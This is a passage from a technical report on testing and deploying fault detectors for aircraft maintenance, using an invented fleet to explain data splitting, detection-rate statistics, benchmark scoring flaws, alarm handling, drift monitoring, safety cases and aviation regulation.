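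A leaky test can also favour the wrong model. When training and testing used separate bearings from the Case Western data, a random forest scored 0.85 and the best neural network 0.75. The healthy data in this collection comes from only one bearing configuration, so any split of it leaks information between training and testing, according to *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024).

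In the invented fleet, engineers should split the data by part as well as by aircraft. Engine 17 flew on aircraft 12 and then on aircraft 31, so all its flights belong on the same side of the split. The test flights should also come from later years than the training flights, because a detector in service always runs on data newer than its training data. For example, engineers could divide the 60 aircraft into four groups of 15, train on the first seven years of three groups, and test on the last three years of the fourth. Repeating this with each group as the test group would give 45,000 test flights and about 18 faults in total.

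In testing, a detector that compares each aircraft with its own past may use that aircraft's earlier healthy flights, since they would also be available in service. These flights do not reveal the fault being tested, because they were recorded before it developed.

### Holding out fault types and operating conditions

Splitting the data by aircraft shows how well the detector recognises faults like the recorded ones. To estimate how it would handle an unrecorded fault, engineers can leave every example of a known fault, such as an unbalanced shaft, out of the data used for training and for setting the threshold, then count how many of those examples the detector flags. For the input check, they train the classifier without that class and count how often the check withholds the classifier's label on those examples.

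The same method works for operating conditions. The fleet's reference data include 2,500 healthy flights from the mountain airfield. If engineers leave all of them out, test the detector on them, and it flags 300, its false-alarm rate in that new condition is 12%, however low the rate is at the coast.

The results for held-out faults are probably optimistic. The engineers chose the vibration indicator partly because it responds to unbalanced shafts, so the detector has the right measurement even when its training data contain no such fault. It may have no suitable measurement for a cracked gear tooth.

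### Seeded faults and simulations

Engineers can create more test cases by damaging parts on purpose, usually on a ground rig, or by altering recorded data. They then know when each fault began and how severe it was, which maintenance logs seldom show.

Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, used this approach on computer storage servers. They made 215 recordings with 171 measurements a minute. Some recordings were fault-free, and in the others they disconnected disks, blocked network traffic or stopped programs at planned times. The failures lasted from one minute to more than nine hours, so researchers can use the data to test how quickly a detector responds. But every recording had the same 18-hour workload, which rules out testing how well a detector works after a change of use.

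Altering old records is cheaper but less realistic. Wen and Chen inserted ten kinds of artificial anomaly into electricity data, including spikes, frozen readings and slow drifts. Each anomaly lasted six readings. They caution that such tests measure how sensitive the forecast errors are, not whether the method finds equipment faults. A simulated crack has a similar weakness, because it changes only the indicators that the programmer expected a crack to change.

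A physical test can mislead if the mechanic's work itself changes the readings. In the Gnat and Tomahawk experiments, refitting an undamaged wing panel was enough to change the vibration readings. If a mechanic opens a gearbox only when inserting a damaged gear, the detector may respond to the reassembly instead of the damage. The mechanic should therefore also open and reassemble the gearbox with its undamaged gear, to see whether that alone raises the score.

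Seeded tests usually contain a far higher proportion of faults than normal service does. *FactoryNet* (2026) uses a robot test set in which 755 of 1,174 episodes are abnormal. A detector with an 80% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 99% on that set, compared with 12% in the invented fleet.

### Running the detector silently

In a silent trial, the detector scores every flight, but mechanics do not see the alarms and work as usual. Engineers freeze the model and threshold beforehand, then compare the alarms with what the mechanics found. If the mechanics could see the alarms, they would look harder at the flagged aircraft, which would inflate the agreement between the alarms and their findings.

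The trial gives a good estimate of the number of alarms, because it includes real weather, sensor faults and missing data. Its estimate of the detection rate is much less reliable, because the fleet averages only 1.5 faults in three months, over 3,750 flights, and has a 22% chance of having none.

The mechanics' findings are also an imperfect record of which aircraft have faults. If both the mechanics and the detector miss a fault, nobody will count it. An alarm on an apparently sound aircraft may be false, or it may be the first sign of an undiscovered fault. Engineers can reduce both problems by having mechanics inspect a random mixture of flagged and unflagged aircraft without telling them which are flagged. The engineers should also agree in advance which alarms are too serious to withhold.

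### What five detections in six faults prove

Suppose the detector catches five of the six faults in a year. The observed detection rate is 83%, but the true rate p could be very different. If the faults are independent, the usual 95% range has a lower end where five or more detections would have only a 2.5% chance,

6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶ = 0.025, which gives p = 0.36,

and an upper end where five or fewer would have only a 2.5% chance,

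1 − p⁶ = 0.025, which gives p = 0.996.

The result is therefore compatible with a detector that misses almost two-thirds of faults and with one that misses almost none.

Counting flights instead of faults makes the range too narrow, because ten flights with the same worn bearing are not ten independent tests. If each of the six faults affected ten flights and the detector flagged 50 of the 60, the same calculation would give about 71% to 92%. Vieira and colleagues had the same problem with the Ottawa data, where up to 240 test segments came from 24 recordings.

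To show a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, engineers need enough successes that a 90% detector would have less than a 5% chance of achieving them. With no misses, the condition is

0.9ⁿ < 0.05,

and the smallest whole number that meets it is 29. At six faults a year, that takes almost five years. A single miss raises the requirement to 45 successes in 46 faults, or nearly eight years. Good detectors will often fail the test, too. One that truly catches 95% of faults has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row.

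### How crack inspectors prove a detection rate

Aerospace inspectors use the same standard of 90% detection with 95% confidence. NASA requires it for inspections of metal parts whose fracture could endanger a crew. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) describes one accepted test, which uses at least 29 specimens with artificial flaws of a single size. Another follows the US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009) and uses at least 40 to 60 flaws of different sizes to estimate the smallest flaw inspectors can find reliably.

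The Air Force uses this crack size to decide how often to inspect. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's bulletin *In-Service Inspection Crack Size Assumptions for Metallic Structures* (2018) lists sizes to assume when engineers have no better data. An inspector who moves a small electromagnetic probe by hand over aluminium should find a crack 0.25 inches long on a flat surface, or 0.5 inches long on a tightly curved one.

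The next inspection must come within half the time a crack takes to grow from the detectable size to the critical one. Suppose a crack takes 3,000 flights to grow from a detectable 0.25 inches to a critical 1 inch. The inspection interval is then at most 1,500 flights, or six years in the invented fleet. If cracks are detectable only from 0.5 inches, growth to the critical length takes about 1,240 flights under the Paris law with m = 3, so the interval falls to about 620 flights, or two and a half years.

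Engineers could test a fault detector in the same way, by measuring its detection rate at several levels of bearing damage. A single overall rate depends on how many severe cases the test includes. The damage-tolerance handbook on the AFGROW website notes that detection is not certain at any practical flaw size, and that results can vary widely when inspectors repeat a demonstration.

Inspectors must also test specimens without flaws, because a method that called every specimen flawed would find every flaw, as Koshti and colleagues point out. In their examples, the goal is a false-call rate of no more than 1%, with 95% confidence. Proving that by counting alone would take 299 specimens without flaws and no false calls. Testing for false calls is easier for an aircraft operator, who has thousands of healthy flights to use.

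The guidebook also gives a method for fewer than 29 flawed specimens. It uses the strength of each signal instead of a hit or miss, and its tables start at ten flaws. The method assumes that the signals follow a known distribution and get stronger as flaws get larger, which is reasonable for ten similar cracks but not for six unrelated engine faults.

### How published scores mislead

Published results usually rest on far more test cases than one fleet can supply, but the choice of measure can make them look better than they are. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would produce far too many alarms. In the main Ottawa test, Vieira and colleagues got an AUROC above 0.967 for three types of bearing fault. At thresholds that detected 90% of these faults, the network's false-alarm rates were 6.5% to 9.1%. In the invented fleet, that would mean about 1,000 to 1,400 false alarms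 a year for each type of fault. Liu and Paparrizos, in *The Elephant in the Room*, give an example of a detector that missed two anomalies despite an AUROC of 0.97. A maintenance team would learn more from the detection rate at a false-alarm rate it could handle, such as 0.1%.

Choosing the threshold after seeing the test faults also inflates results. If engineers lower the threshold until it catches the weakest fault in the test, any detector will have a detection rate of 100%. Choosing among detectors has a similar effect. If engineers try 20 versions on the same six faults, and each version has an independent 50% chance of catching each fault, there is a 90% chance that at least one version will catch five or more. Engineers should make these choices on one set of faults and report the result on another, although that leaves even fewer faults for each.

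#### Point adjustment

Many papers on time series use a scoring rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags any reading during an abnormal event, the rule counts every reading in that event as detected.

Suppose a record has 10,000 readings, including five faults that last 100 readings each, and a program flags 2% of readings at random. The program has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of flagging at least one reading in any given fault, and point adjustment then counts all 100 readings in that fault as detected. On average, it gets credit for about 434 of the 500 faulty readings and raises 190 false alarms, which gives an F1 score of about 0.77. Without point adjustment, it detects ten faulty readings on average, and the F1 score is about 0.03.

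The idea behind the rule is sensible, because a mechanic needs only one alarm to find a fault. But the rule counts one hit as 100 correct detections and each false alarm as only one error. A fairer method would count the number of faults caught and the number of separate false alarms.

#### From the first critiques to TSB-AD

In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) argued that much of the field's apparent progress might be an illusion. They found that most of the examples in popular collections from Yahoo, NASA and others had at least one of four flaws: anomalies that were trivially easy to find, unrealistically many anomalies, wrong labels, or anomalies that fell mostly near the end of the record.

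The last flaw matters for machinery because many test records end when the machine fails. In Wen and Chen's engine test, the abnormal flights were each engine's last 30 before failure. A program that only counted flights would rank all of an engine's abnormal flights above its normal ones without using any sensor data.

In 2022, Kim and colleagues criticised the point-adjustment scoring rule. *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) reports their finding that, on most of the benchmark data sets, random scores beat the leading methods under this rule but had the worst ordinary F1 score.

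Liu and Paparrizos responded to both critiques in 2024 with TSB-AD, a collection of 1,070 checked time series from 40 data sets. Under point adjustment, a random score still ranked 26th against 32 real detectors. They recommend VUS-PR, a measure that summarises precision and detection rate over all thresholds and allows for small timing errors. By this measure, simple statistical methods did well, and the best method for single sensors was Sub-PCA, which applies principal component analysis to short stretches of data.

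Newer methods have since performed better. *No Scale Left Behind* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MSCAD, an autoencoder that examines short, medium and long stretches of data together. The table gives average VUS-PR from the paper's comparison.

| Method | Single sensor | Several sensors |
|---|---|---|
| MSCAD | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| PaAno | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Sub-PCA | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| TimesNet | 0.26 | 0.19 |
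| Anomaly Transformer | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| DCdetector | 0.09 | 0.10 |

MSCAD used the same settings for every series, so its lead did not come from tuning it to each one. Deep learning alone does not explain the lead either, since the three lowest scores also belong to deep networks.

The ranking may not hold for aircraft data. MSCAD scores each sensor separately and averages the results, so it could miss flight B, where exhaust temperature and fuel flow were each ordinary but did not match. Averaging could also hide a fault in one of 40 indicators. Liu, Lee and Paparrizos note more generally in *TSB-AutoAD* that a model that does well on one data set may fail on another.

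In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested whether random scores could still rate well on the newer measures. Under VUS-PR, a single random attempt came within 10% of the best real detector's result on only 2% of 250 series. For the best of 41 random attempts, the share was 8% under VUS-PR, 60% under VUS-ROC (a relative of AUROC) and 98% under affiliation F1, which rewards alarms close in time to an event. The choice of measure therefore matters most when researchers report only their best run.

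### What image benchmarks corrected

In tests of input checks on photographs, some images in the "unfamiliar" sets showed objects that the classifier knew. If 10% of a test set is mislabelled in this way, a perfect detector will appear to miss 10% of unfamiliar images. *In or Out?* (2023) introduced a cleaner set called NINCO. It contains 5,879 images from 64 classes, and its creators inspected every image by hand, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). Many detectors worked better than earlier tests had suggested. But many combinations of detector and classifier failed even simple checks, so a detector that suits one network may be useless with another.

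Maintenance records can contain the same error. If the log lists the removal of a sound part as a failure, the test will count a missed fault when the detector correctly raises no alarm, so someone should check each of the few test faults against workshop reports.

Researchers had tested their methods under different rules, so *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compares nearly 40 methods under one set of rules, using the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. It also tests whether a method accepts familiar objects in unfamiliar forms, as it should. The equivalent for an aircraft fleet is a healthy flight from a hot airfield.

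These testing methods apply to machines better than the rankings do. The fleet's classifier has three classes and 40 indicators, and the features it would learn are very different from those of a network trained on 1,000 kinds of object. Engineers can use the rankings to choose candidate detectors, but they need to compare them on held-out faults from their own machines.

### Deliberate interference

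None of these tests accounts for deliberate tampering. Someone could alter flight data to hide a fault, or to trigger false alarms that ground healthy aircraft.

A small change to the inputs can hide a fault only if the fault's score is just above the limit. Hiding a fault with a much higher score takes a larger change, which a mechanic or a comparison with another sensor is more likely to reveal. Image detectors can be more sensitive to small changes. Random pixel noise was enough to disrupt Muhamath's bottle detector, and the filter that fixed this problem made detection worse on other products. Changes designed to cause errors in a particular model are a harder test than random noise.

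Corrupted reference data can do more lasting harm, because the detector compares every later flight with them. In Bershtman and Cohen's comparison, ordinary unlabelled anomalies in these data weakened every detector, though isolation forest much less than nearest neighbours. Someone who could choose which records to corrupt would probably do more damage. Robust methods such as MCD recover much of the lost performance, but an intruder who knew their limits could make the false records resemble gradual wear.

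The people best placed to alter maintenance data are those who already handle it, such as technicians who download flight records, contractors who process them and suppliers who update the software. An outsider would first need access to one of their systems. Some may intend sabotage, but a technician might also falsify an entry to hide a missed inspection. Operators can limit the risk by keeping copies of the original records that no one can change, logging every change to the working data, and requiring a second person to approve new reference data. Comparing the flight data with physical inspections also helps, provided the same person does not control both.

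## Using the detector in service and judging it safe

After a detector has passed its tests, people have to decide how to respond to its alarms. Their decisions affect both the aircraft and the records that engineers later use to judge and retrain the detector.

### From alarm to decision

Suppose aircraft 23 in the invented fleet normally vibrates at 3.6 mm/s in cruise, with a standard deviation of 0.3 mm/s. On its last three flights it vibrated at 4.5, 4.7 and 4.9 mm/s, and the detector raised an alarm. The engineer on duty takes these steps:

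1. Check the sensor. The engineer looks for frozen, missing or impossible readings and compares a second sensor on the same engine. Here both sensors show the rise.
2. Compare earlier flights. A jump straight after a maintenance job would point to the job. On aircraft 23, the last work on the engine was two months ago and vibration has climbed from flight to flight, which suggests wear.
3. Compare sister aircraft. If others on the same mission had changed too, the cause might be weather, fuel or a software update. None has.
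4. Inspect. The mechanic starts with the fault that the classifier suggests but also examines neighbouring parts, because the label may be wrong.
5. Record the finding, including a finding of no fault.

The first three steps take an engineer perhaps half an hour and can avoid many inspections. At the middle limit in the earlier cost example, the detector raised 60 false alarms and caught four faults a year. If the engineer can dismiss 50 of those false alarms, the fleet saves $150,000 a year at $3,000 per inspection. But a missed fault costs $500,000, so the saving disappears if the engineer also dismisses about one in 13 of the real faults (0.3 a year). An unclear result should therefore lead to an inspection.

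The record should give the score, the model version, and what the mechanic examined and found. If the workshop later opens a removed part, the same record should include the part's condition. "Inspected, no fault found" and "not inspected" need separate codes, because only the first is evidence that the alarm was false.

### When to withhold the classifier's answer

The system should withhold the classifier's label if the input check rejects the flight, a sensor the classifier needs is missing, the reference data contain too few flights in that operating condition, or two classes have similar probabilities. The screen should then show "no diagnosis" and the reason. It should never show "healthy" by default, and any alarm from the fault detector should stay active. For the cracked gear tooth, the mechanic would see a high abnormality score without a misleading instruction to balance the shaft.

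Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review from the University of York, that a system may work safely in conditions its designers did not foresee. But its safety evidence assumed particular conditions, so nobody can guarantee its performance outside them. At a new hot airfield, engineers can start using the classifier's answers again once they have checked enough of them.

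### Which scheduled inspections must stay

A detector can replace an inspection only if the fault leaves a trace in the data early enough for someone to act. The faults in the F-15's longeron and the MD-11's bearing race left no trace in the engine data, so inspections for structural cracks and corrosion have to continue. In *Military Readiness*, testimony to the US Senate for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Maurer (2026) reports that US Air Force depots keep finding corrosion and stress cracks that nobody knew about before the aircraft arrived. Officials told GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that this unplanned work is a major cause of delays and is getting worse as the aircraft age.

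Inspections of equipment that an aircraft seldom uses must also continue once a detector is in service. In November 2026 Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, ordered more frequent checks of valves in the de-icing systems of ATR turboprops. According to UA.News' *European aviation regulator introduces ATR aircraft checks every 160 hours* (2026), a faulty valve may go unnoticed until the aircraft meets ice. For some versions, the longest permitted interval between checks fell from 1,050 flight hours to 160. If a valve is equally likely to fail at any time, a fault goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, so the change cuts that average from 525 hours to 80. Data from flights in warm, dry air may contain no sign of the fault for a detector to find.

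Engineers have a better case for lengthening an inspection interval when the detector has a proven detection rate for the relevant fault. Even then, they could lengthen the interval on 45 aircraft and keep the old one on the other 15, chosen at random. Inspections of those 15 would show how many faults the detector misses.

### How acting on alarms distorts the records

If mechanics inspect only flagged aircraft, some missed faults never enter the log. Suppose six faults develop in a year and the detector catches four. One of the two missed faults causes a breakdown and is logged. The workshop removes the part with the other fault during a routine overhaul and scraps it without examining it. The log then contains five faults, four of them caught, so the detection rate appears to be 80% when it is 67%. Examining a random sample of unflagged aircraft and scrapped parts would reduce this error.

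Successful repairs cause a different problem, because they prevent the breakdowns that a new model would need to learn from. The labels used for retraining therefore get worse as the old detector catches more faults. Suppose engineers retrain a model to predict breakdowns, and each fault shows in ten flights before it is repaired or causes a breakdown. This time, both missed faults cause breakdowns. The four repaired faults contribute 40 flights labelled "no breakdown followed", and the two missed faults contribute 20 labelled "breakdown followed". If the readings look alike, the new model learns that they lead to a breakdown one time in three, although without repairs they always would have. If the old detector had caught five of the six faults, the new model would have learned a figure of one in six.

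If part replacements are used as the label and mechanics replace a part after every alarm, every alarm appears correct, including the false ones. The best label is what the workshop found when it opened the part. If nobody opened the part, engineers should treat the outcome as unknown. Survival analysis can use such cases by recording that the part lasted at least until its removal. However, the usual methods assume that the reason for a part's removal is unrelated to its condition, which is false when an alarm prompted the removal.

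Too many alarms also damage the records, because mechanics faced with so many alarms stop investigating each one properly. They can also mean that fewer faults are found, if the workshop can't inspect every alarm. Suppose it has time for 100 inspections a year. At the loosest limit in the cost example, it would receive 605 alarms, five of them real. If it picked 100 at random, it would find 0.8 faults a year on average. At the less sensitive middle limit, it would receive 64 alarms, so it could inspect them all and find four faults.

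Some overloaded mechanics may close an alarm without investigating it and enter "no fault found". If engineers then retrain the detector on these entries, any real faults among them become training examples of healthy flight. Hodge and colleagues describe a comparison of 20 OOD detection methods in which unreliable labels clearly reduced performance, by amounts that were hard to predict.

GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit of predictive maintenance in the US Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force, gives some evidence of this pressure. It reports that maintenance staff were overburdened and sometimes reluctant to use predictive maintenance. At one site, they said that documenting it separately took time away from more urgent work. GAO did not count ignored alarms, so these findings do not measure alarm fatigue, but they make gaps in the records likely. Sometimes staff cannot act on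 an alarm. Air Force officials told GAO that they had no spare parts to support predictive maintenance on the KC-135 tanker. When staff do not act on an alarm, the log should therefore record whether they doubted it or lacked the parts.

### Monitoring the detector itself

A change too small to notice on one flight can be clear over many. Suppose exhaust temperature has a standard deviation of 10 °C from flight to flight, and its average rises by 1 °C. No single reading would look unusual. But the fleet makes 1,250 flights a month, so the monthly average has a standard error of only 0.28 °C if the flights are independent, and the rise is 3.5 times that. In practice the flights are not independent, because they share aircraft and weather, so engineers should compare each month with the same month in earlier years and base the limit on how much past months differed.

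Averages can stay the same while combinations of readings change. *Rule-based out-of-distribution detection* (De Bernardi, Narteni and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to check batches of flights for such changes. A program first learns if-then rules from the training data, such as "if vibration is below 4 mm/s and oil temperature is below 90 °C, the engine is healthy". It then calculates the share of each batch that meets each rule's conditions. The table shows invented figures for three rules.

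| | Training month A | Training month B | Training month C | Month in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 60% | 58% | 62% | 50% |
| Rule 2 | 30% | 31% | 29% | 35% |
| Rule 3 | 10% | 11% | 9% | 15% |

The method counts a batch as OOD if most of its comparisons with the training batches fall outside the training range on at least one measure. One of these measures adds up the absolute differences between two batches. Any two training months differ by 4 to 8 percentage points on this measure. The month in service differs from months A, B and C by 20, 16 and 24 points, so the program flags it. The result does not show whether the missions, the sensors or the engines have changed, so engineers still have to investigate.

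Losing a sensor can make a detector look better by reducing false alarms. Suppose the sensor that supplies six of the 40 independent indicators fails, and the software fills the gaps with average values. A healthy flight's squared distance then averages 34 instead of 40. With the limit still at 73.4, the false-alarm rate falls from 0.1% to about 0.01%. Mechanics might welcome fewer alarms, but the detector can no longer find faults that affect only those six indicators. The system should report the loss, lower the limit to about 65 for the 34 remaining indicators, and list the faults it no longer covers.

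Engineers should therefore investigate unusually few alarms as well as unusually many, and track the share of flights on which the system withholds its answer. A simple monthly test is to run stored records of known faults through the live system and compare the scores with those recorded when the system was approved. This would quickly reveal a software update that had changed a unit of measurement or swapped two columns.

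If the data have changed permanently, the engineers may need to retrain. Hodge and colleagues stress that this can mean updating the main model, the OOD detector and the safety evidence together. The engineers also need to set a new threshold, because the new model's scores may have a different scale. Before the switch, the new version should run silently beside the old one, and someone outside the development team should approve it. If the new version misses a stored fault that the old one caught, the engineers need to find out why, even if it catches more faults overall. They should keep the old version ready in case the new one performs badly, and record which version scored each flight.

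### What the US military has reported

According to DefenseScoop, most of the US Air Force's work on AI for maintenance in August 2026 still consisted of experiments or market research. But the service was already applying an algorithm and old maintenance data to engines of the T-38 jet trainer and the C-130 transport, and planned to add the F100 fighter engine. It was also experimenting with tools to identify the F-16 parts most likely to keep a jet on the ground. Col. Timothy Spaulding, who oversees bomber programmes, said that turning old data into reliable insights was "super easy to say and very difficult to do in practice". RAND's trouble extracting A-10C records supports that view.

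The Air Force's official system for predictive maintenance is PANDA, the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant, which uses software from C3.ai. The best-known result for C3.ai's software comes from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military. DIU's *C3.ai, Inc. — Predictive Maintenance* reports that the Air Force had 40% less unscheduled maintenance on high-priority aircraft subsystems after adopting the tool, and that the Army recorded 24% fewer severe malfunctions in flight. DIU does not name PANDA, list the subsystems or explain how the services measured the changes.

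A before-and-after comparison like this can exaggerate the benefit. Suppose the invented fleet has 60 subsystems, each averaging ten unscheduled repairs a year, with random variation. The five with the most repairs in one year will average about 16. If engineers then use a new tool on those five and it has no effect, repairs will probably still fall back to about ten the next year, a drop of more than a third. Real subsystems differ in reliability, so the drop would usually be smaller. But Air Force officials told GAO that they choose components partly by how much each one reduces availability, so chance could explain some of the 40%. Comparing the chosen subsystems with similar ones left out of the programme would help to show whether it does.

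GAO collected other examples. Air Force officials credited predictive maintenance with eliminating 84 hours of unscheduled work on eight C-5 cargo aircraft in under two years, and valued this at $1.2 million. That is about $14,000 an hour, so most of the sum must cover something other than wages. On a B-1 bomber, data analysis located a shorted wire that mechanics could not find. On an Army Apache helicopter, sensors detected a fault in a nose gearbox that might have failed within a few hours.

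GAO concluded that the services had encouraging examples from limited experience but generally lacked measures to evaluate the results. Army aviation officials said they could not show that predictive maintenance had caused any improvement in readiness. The Navy was ahead of the others and measured what share of its maintenance was unplanned. Its goal for the F/A-18 fighter was to cut that share from 40% to 20%. However, false alarms can lower this share without preventing any breakdowns. If 40 of 100 jobs are unplanned, and mechanics then replace 100 sound parts because of false alarms, the share falls to 40 in 200, or 20%. The Navy has since added measures that are harder to improve in this way, such as maintenance hours per flight hour and average time between failures.

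GAO made 16 recommendations and lists nine as implemented and seven as open. As of January 2026, the services had provided no updates on the open ones.

| Recommendation | Army | Marine Corps | Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one organisation in charge | Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Write an implementation plan | Done | Open | Done | Done |
| Set measures and goals | Open | Open | Done | Open |
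| Monitor and report results | Open | Open | Done | Open |

The Air Force had expected to finish its measures by December 2025 and its monitoring procedures by June 2026.

Even a well-measured drop in unscheduled maintenance would show little about unfamiliar faults. Suppose one of the invented fleet's 600 unscheduled repairs a year, most of them minor, is for a fault nobody has seen before. A tool that predicts common failures could cut the total by 40%, to 360, whether or not it caught the new fault. A tool that caught only the new fault would cut the total by less than 0.2%. The Apache and B-1 cases show that monitoring can find faults that people might otherwise miss. To learn how well it finds new faults, the services would need to publish misses as well as successes, and test their tools on fault types left out of the training data.

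### The evidence a safety case needs

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Hodge and colleagues wrote about autonomous systems such as cars and robots, which act on their own outputs. The same kinds of evidence apply to a maintenance detector, although it only advises people. This usually leaves more time to respond but adds the risk that someone ignores the advice.

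#### Operating limits

The safety case should state which aircraft, parts, sensors and missions the detector covers. Hodge and colleagues distinguish several ways a model can fall short of its intended range, and each needs a different remedy.

| Problem | Example in the invented fleet | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The flight is outside the stated limits | Aerobatics, when the limits cover only navigation flights | Withhold the answer or extend the limits |
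| The limits include the flight, but the data do not | A hot July take-off from the mountain airfield | Collect data or narrow the limits |
| The data include similar flights, but the model learned them badly | Early bearing wear labelled "healthy" | Improve the model and test it again |

An input check may detect the first two problems but will probably miss the last, because the flight looks familiar.

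The safety case should also cover what happens outside the model's training conditions. De Bernardi and colleagues reproduce an EASA scale for this, on which the model may still be accurate, may be wrong without causing danger, or may create danger. In the invented fleet, the model could, respectively, give a correct label at a new airfield, prompt a needless inspection of a sound engine, or label a cracked gear tooth "unbalanced shaft". Tests should include all three cases, in simulation if necessary.

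#### Error rates

Hodge and colleagues recommend setting a measurable target, such as a stated false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, rather than vaguely asking for a "robust" detector. They also warn that a high score does not prove a system is safe, since one that is right 99% of the time can still cause serious harm in the other 1%.

Safety depends on how often a dangerous fault gets past every protection. Suppose one dangerous fault develops each year, and the detector misses 20% of such faults while scheduled inspections miss 30%. If the misses are independent, both will miss 6% of the faults, or about one every 17 years. If both tend to miss the same faults, such as cracks deep inside a part, they could both miss as many as 20%, or one every five years. The safety case therefore needs evidence that the two methods fail for different reasons.

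#### Response time

The detector has to leave enough time for people to act. Suppose bearing damage becomes detectable 30 flights before failure. The detector needs up to 12 flights to raise an alarm, an engineer may take three more to review it, and the workshop promises an inspection within the next ten. Together these steps can take 25 flights, leaving a margin of five, which an absent engineer or a full hangar could use up. This process is too slow for a bearing that fails four flights after damage begins, so the aircraft needs either an immediate warning in flight or scheduled replacement of the bearing.

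Very few of the papers that Hodge and colleagues reviewed report how long their methods take to run, and fewer still report the worst-case time. This omission is serious for a robot that must brake in time. A maintenance program can run for several minutes between flights, so delays caused by people matter more than its run time.

#### A safe fallback

When the system withholds its answer or stops working, the operator needs another way to keep the aircraft safe. For maintenance, this usually means going back to fixed limits on individual readings and to the original inspection schedule. This works only if the workshop still has the people, tools and manuals for it. If 20 aircraft move to a hot airfield and the system withholds its answers for all of them, the workshop may have to inspect all 20 in the same week. An operator that cut its staff because the detector worked well might be unable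 to do so. If the workshop cannot inspect an aircraft in time, the safe fallback is to ground it.

### Civil rules and military approvals

EASA has not finished its rules for AI. It published its first proposal in November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal sets general standards for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026, and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal is meant to apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, said it was planned for 2026.

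EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how much they do without people. A detector that helps an engineer decide on an inspection would probably be Level 1, which covers assistance to human users. If it ordered or cancelled inspections automatically under human supervision, it would probably be Level 2. Level 3 covers operation with little or no real-time human intervention. EASA addressed Level 3 in draft technical guidance, which it released in June 2026 for a ten-week consultation.

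The main technical standard for developing aeronautical systems that use machine learning is also unfinished. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing it together, as ARP6983 and ED-324 respectively. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. As of October 2026, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Documents with example uses and supporting information are due in June 2027. An operator can use the draft to plan what evidence to collect, but cannot yet show compliance with a published standard.

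EASA's rules do not cover aircraft on military duty, and each US service approves the airworthiness of its own aircraft. The Air Force bases its approvals on MIL-HDBK-516, a military handbook of airworthiness criteria. The engineers responsible for an aircraft type must agree to changes in its structural inspections, and software needs a separate security approval before it can run on military networks. The security approval does not show that a detector finds faults. A civil certificate could support a military application, but it would not cover conditions missing from the civil tests, such as aerobatics, weapons loads or wartime use.

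### Acceptance checklist

An operator should be able to confirm each of these points before relying on a detector:

- The engineers have listed the aircraft, sensors and conditions that the detector covers, and the important faults that it cannot detect.
- They have measured its detection and false-alarm rates at the chosen threshold, on aircraft and years outside the training data, and have stated the uncertainty.
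- They have tested it on fault types and operating conditions held out of training.
- The longest delay from detectable damage to inspection is shorter than the time to failure.
- A withheld answer leads to a specific inspection, and the workshop has the staff to carry it out.
- Scheduled inspections continue unless the responsible authority has approved a change.
- Every alarm ends with a recorded finding, and "not inspected" has its own code.
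- A named person checks every month for drift, lost sensors and changed scores on stored faults.
- Nobody can change the model, threshold or reference data without a new test, independent approval and a way to restore the old version.
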